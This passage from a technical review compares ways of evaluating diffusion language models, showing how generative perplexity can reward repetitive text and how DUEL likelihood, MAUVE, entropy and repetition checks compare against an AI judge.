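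The second comparison was between MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model distilled to generate text in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct had lower perplexity in all eight settings, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7, under both GPT-2 Large and the much newer Qwen3-8B-Base. GroupEval's main judge rated MDLM higher on quality in seven settings, with a tie in the eighth, and higher on diversity in all eight. The researchers noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole chunks of sensible sentences, which would lower perplexity without greatly reducing unigram entropy.

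This comparison used only 40 texts per model in each setting, so the individual differences are rough estimates. The overall pattern is more reliable, and the agreement between the two scorers suggests that a better scorer would not have fixed the problem.

### Choosing a sampler by likelihood

Masked diffusion models can also be compared without scoring generated text. DUEL calculates the exact likelihood of real text under a deterministic rule for filling positions. Turok and colleagues used it to choose between three such rules for the same network: left to right, highest confidence first, and largest margin first, where the margin is the gap in probability between the network's two most likely tokens. The ELBO cannot distinguish between these rules because it assumes a random order whichever rule the model uses.

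They tested a 110-million-parameter block diffusion model and the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, filling in one, two, four or eight tokens at a time. That makes 12 pairs of rules for each model. For each pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 compared about 500 pairs of texts, in both orders and without knowing which rule had produced them. In 14 of the 24 cases, its preference was clear enough to rule out chance. The table shows how often each measure picked the same winner:

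| Measure | Small model, clear cases | LLaDA, clear cases | All 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUEL perplexity | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 21 |
| MAUVE | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 16 |
| Generative perplexity | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 15 |

Generative perplexity agreed with the judge in 8 of the 14 clear cases, barely better than chance, but it agreed in every clear case on LLaDA and did very poorly on the small model. When the small model filled in several tokens at once, the left-to-right rule produced the most repetitive text, which generative perplexity ranked best and the judge ranked worst. The unigram entropy of that text was between 4.0 and 4.6, compared with about 4.9 for the other rules, so an evaluator who checked entropy as well as generative perplexity would have had a warning.

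Because DUEL scores real text, a rule cannot improve its score by making the output less varied. However, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 14 cases come from only two networks and three rules and so are not independent. The judge also read texts in pairs, so the test does not show how well DUEL detects a model that keeps writing the same thing, although in principle a likelihood on real text penalizes this heavily. DUEL also does not reflect token-selection methods such as drawing only from the *k* most likely tokens.

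A likelihood also has to describe the whole sampler, not just the network's individual predictions. In Amin and colleagues' experiments, lowering the temperature to 0.9 improved the generated text, but it made the network worse at predicting masked tokens in real text in all 15 combinations of network and step count. When a model fills in several positions at once, it draws them independently and may pair "New" with "Angeles". A lower temperature makes such mismatches rarer, which can outweigh the damage to each prediction. DUEL accounts for these independent draws, but a loss calculated one masked token at a time does not.

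### Generative perplexity under one fixed protocol

Some researchers still defend generative perplexity for limited uses. In *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal*, Sedykh, Sorokin and Malykh (2026) accept that it can be unreliable but use it as a relative measure between configurations with identical training and sampling protocols. To save computation, they replaced a large masked diffusion model with a smaller one for 250 of 1,000 generation steps, and compared schedules to find which steps to replace. They generated 1,600 texts for each schedule and also reported entropy.

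The best schedule used the small model at the beginning and the end. It raised generative perplexity by 3.4% and saved about 17% of the computation. Using the small model for steps in the middle did the most harm.

This is a sensible use of the score because every schedule used the same two networks, number of steps and amount of computation, and entropy stayed stable. A second measurement also pointed to the middle steps. The two networks' predictions for the same partly masked texts differed most at intermediate amounts of masking. This measurement doesn't use a scoring model, so bias in GPT-2's scores cannot explain the result.

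Identical sampling settings are a less reliable basis for comparison when the networks differ, because one temperature can suit one network better than another. Amin and colleagues compared an MDLM network after 20,800 training steps with the same network after 915,000. With the standard sampler and only 2 to 8 generation steps, the briefly trained version had better generative perplexity, by a factor of 1.4 at 4 steps. The longer-trained version was better at predicting masked tokens throughout, so a developer who relied on generative perplexity at these fixed settings would have stopped training far too early. The briefly trained version lost its advantage when Amin and colleagues sharpened the sampling enough.

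A protocol also has to specify every sampling setting that affects the scores, including numerical precision. Jiang and colleagues report a generative perplexity of 42.25 and an entropy of 5.28 for MDLM, while Franca and Tong report 110.5 and 5.64, both with 1,024 steps. These are close to MDLM's usual scores with 32-bit and 64-bit sampling respectively, so precision probably explains most of the difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that recent continuous models compare favourably with discrete ones on generative perplexity. If the low figures for MDLM and SEDD come from 32-bit sampling, 64-bit sampling would widen the continuous models' lead, but it would also raise the discrete models' entropy.

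In *RangeSWA*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) add more safeguards to their study of how to make continuous diffusion models write texts longer than those they trained on. They compare methods only within the same model and text length, flag any result with a mean entropy below 5.0, and report the share of four-word sequences that repeat. Judged by generative perplexity alone, ELF-M's ordinary attention method would have looked better than the new one. On texts of about 8,000 tokens, the ordinary method had a generative perplexity of 3.84, but its entropy was 0.80 and 95% of its four-word sequences were repeats. The new method had a generative perplexity of 32.13, with an entropy of 6.21 and 1.2% repeats.

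A fixed entropy threshold of 5.0 is too low for texts of that length. Longer texts use more different words, and under the new method ELF-M's entropy rose from 5.20 at about 1,000 tokens to 6.21 at 8,000. A model that wrote a good passage of 1,000 tokens and repeated it eight times would keep an entropy of about 5.2 and pass, although its four-word repetition rate would be high. Neither check compares one text with another, so a model that wrote the same good 8,000-token text every time would pass both. To detect this, the evaluator would also need to measure the overlap between texts.
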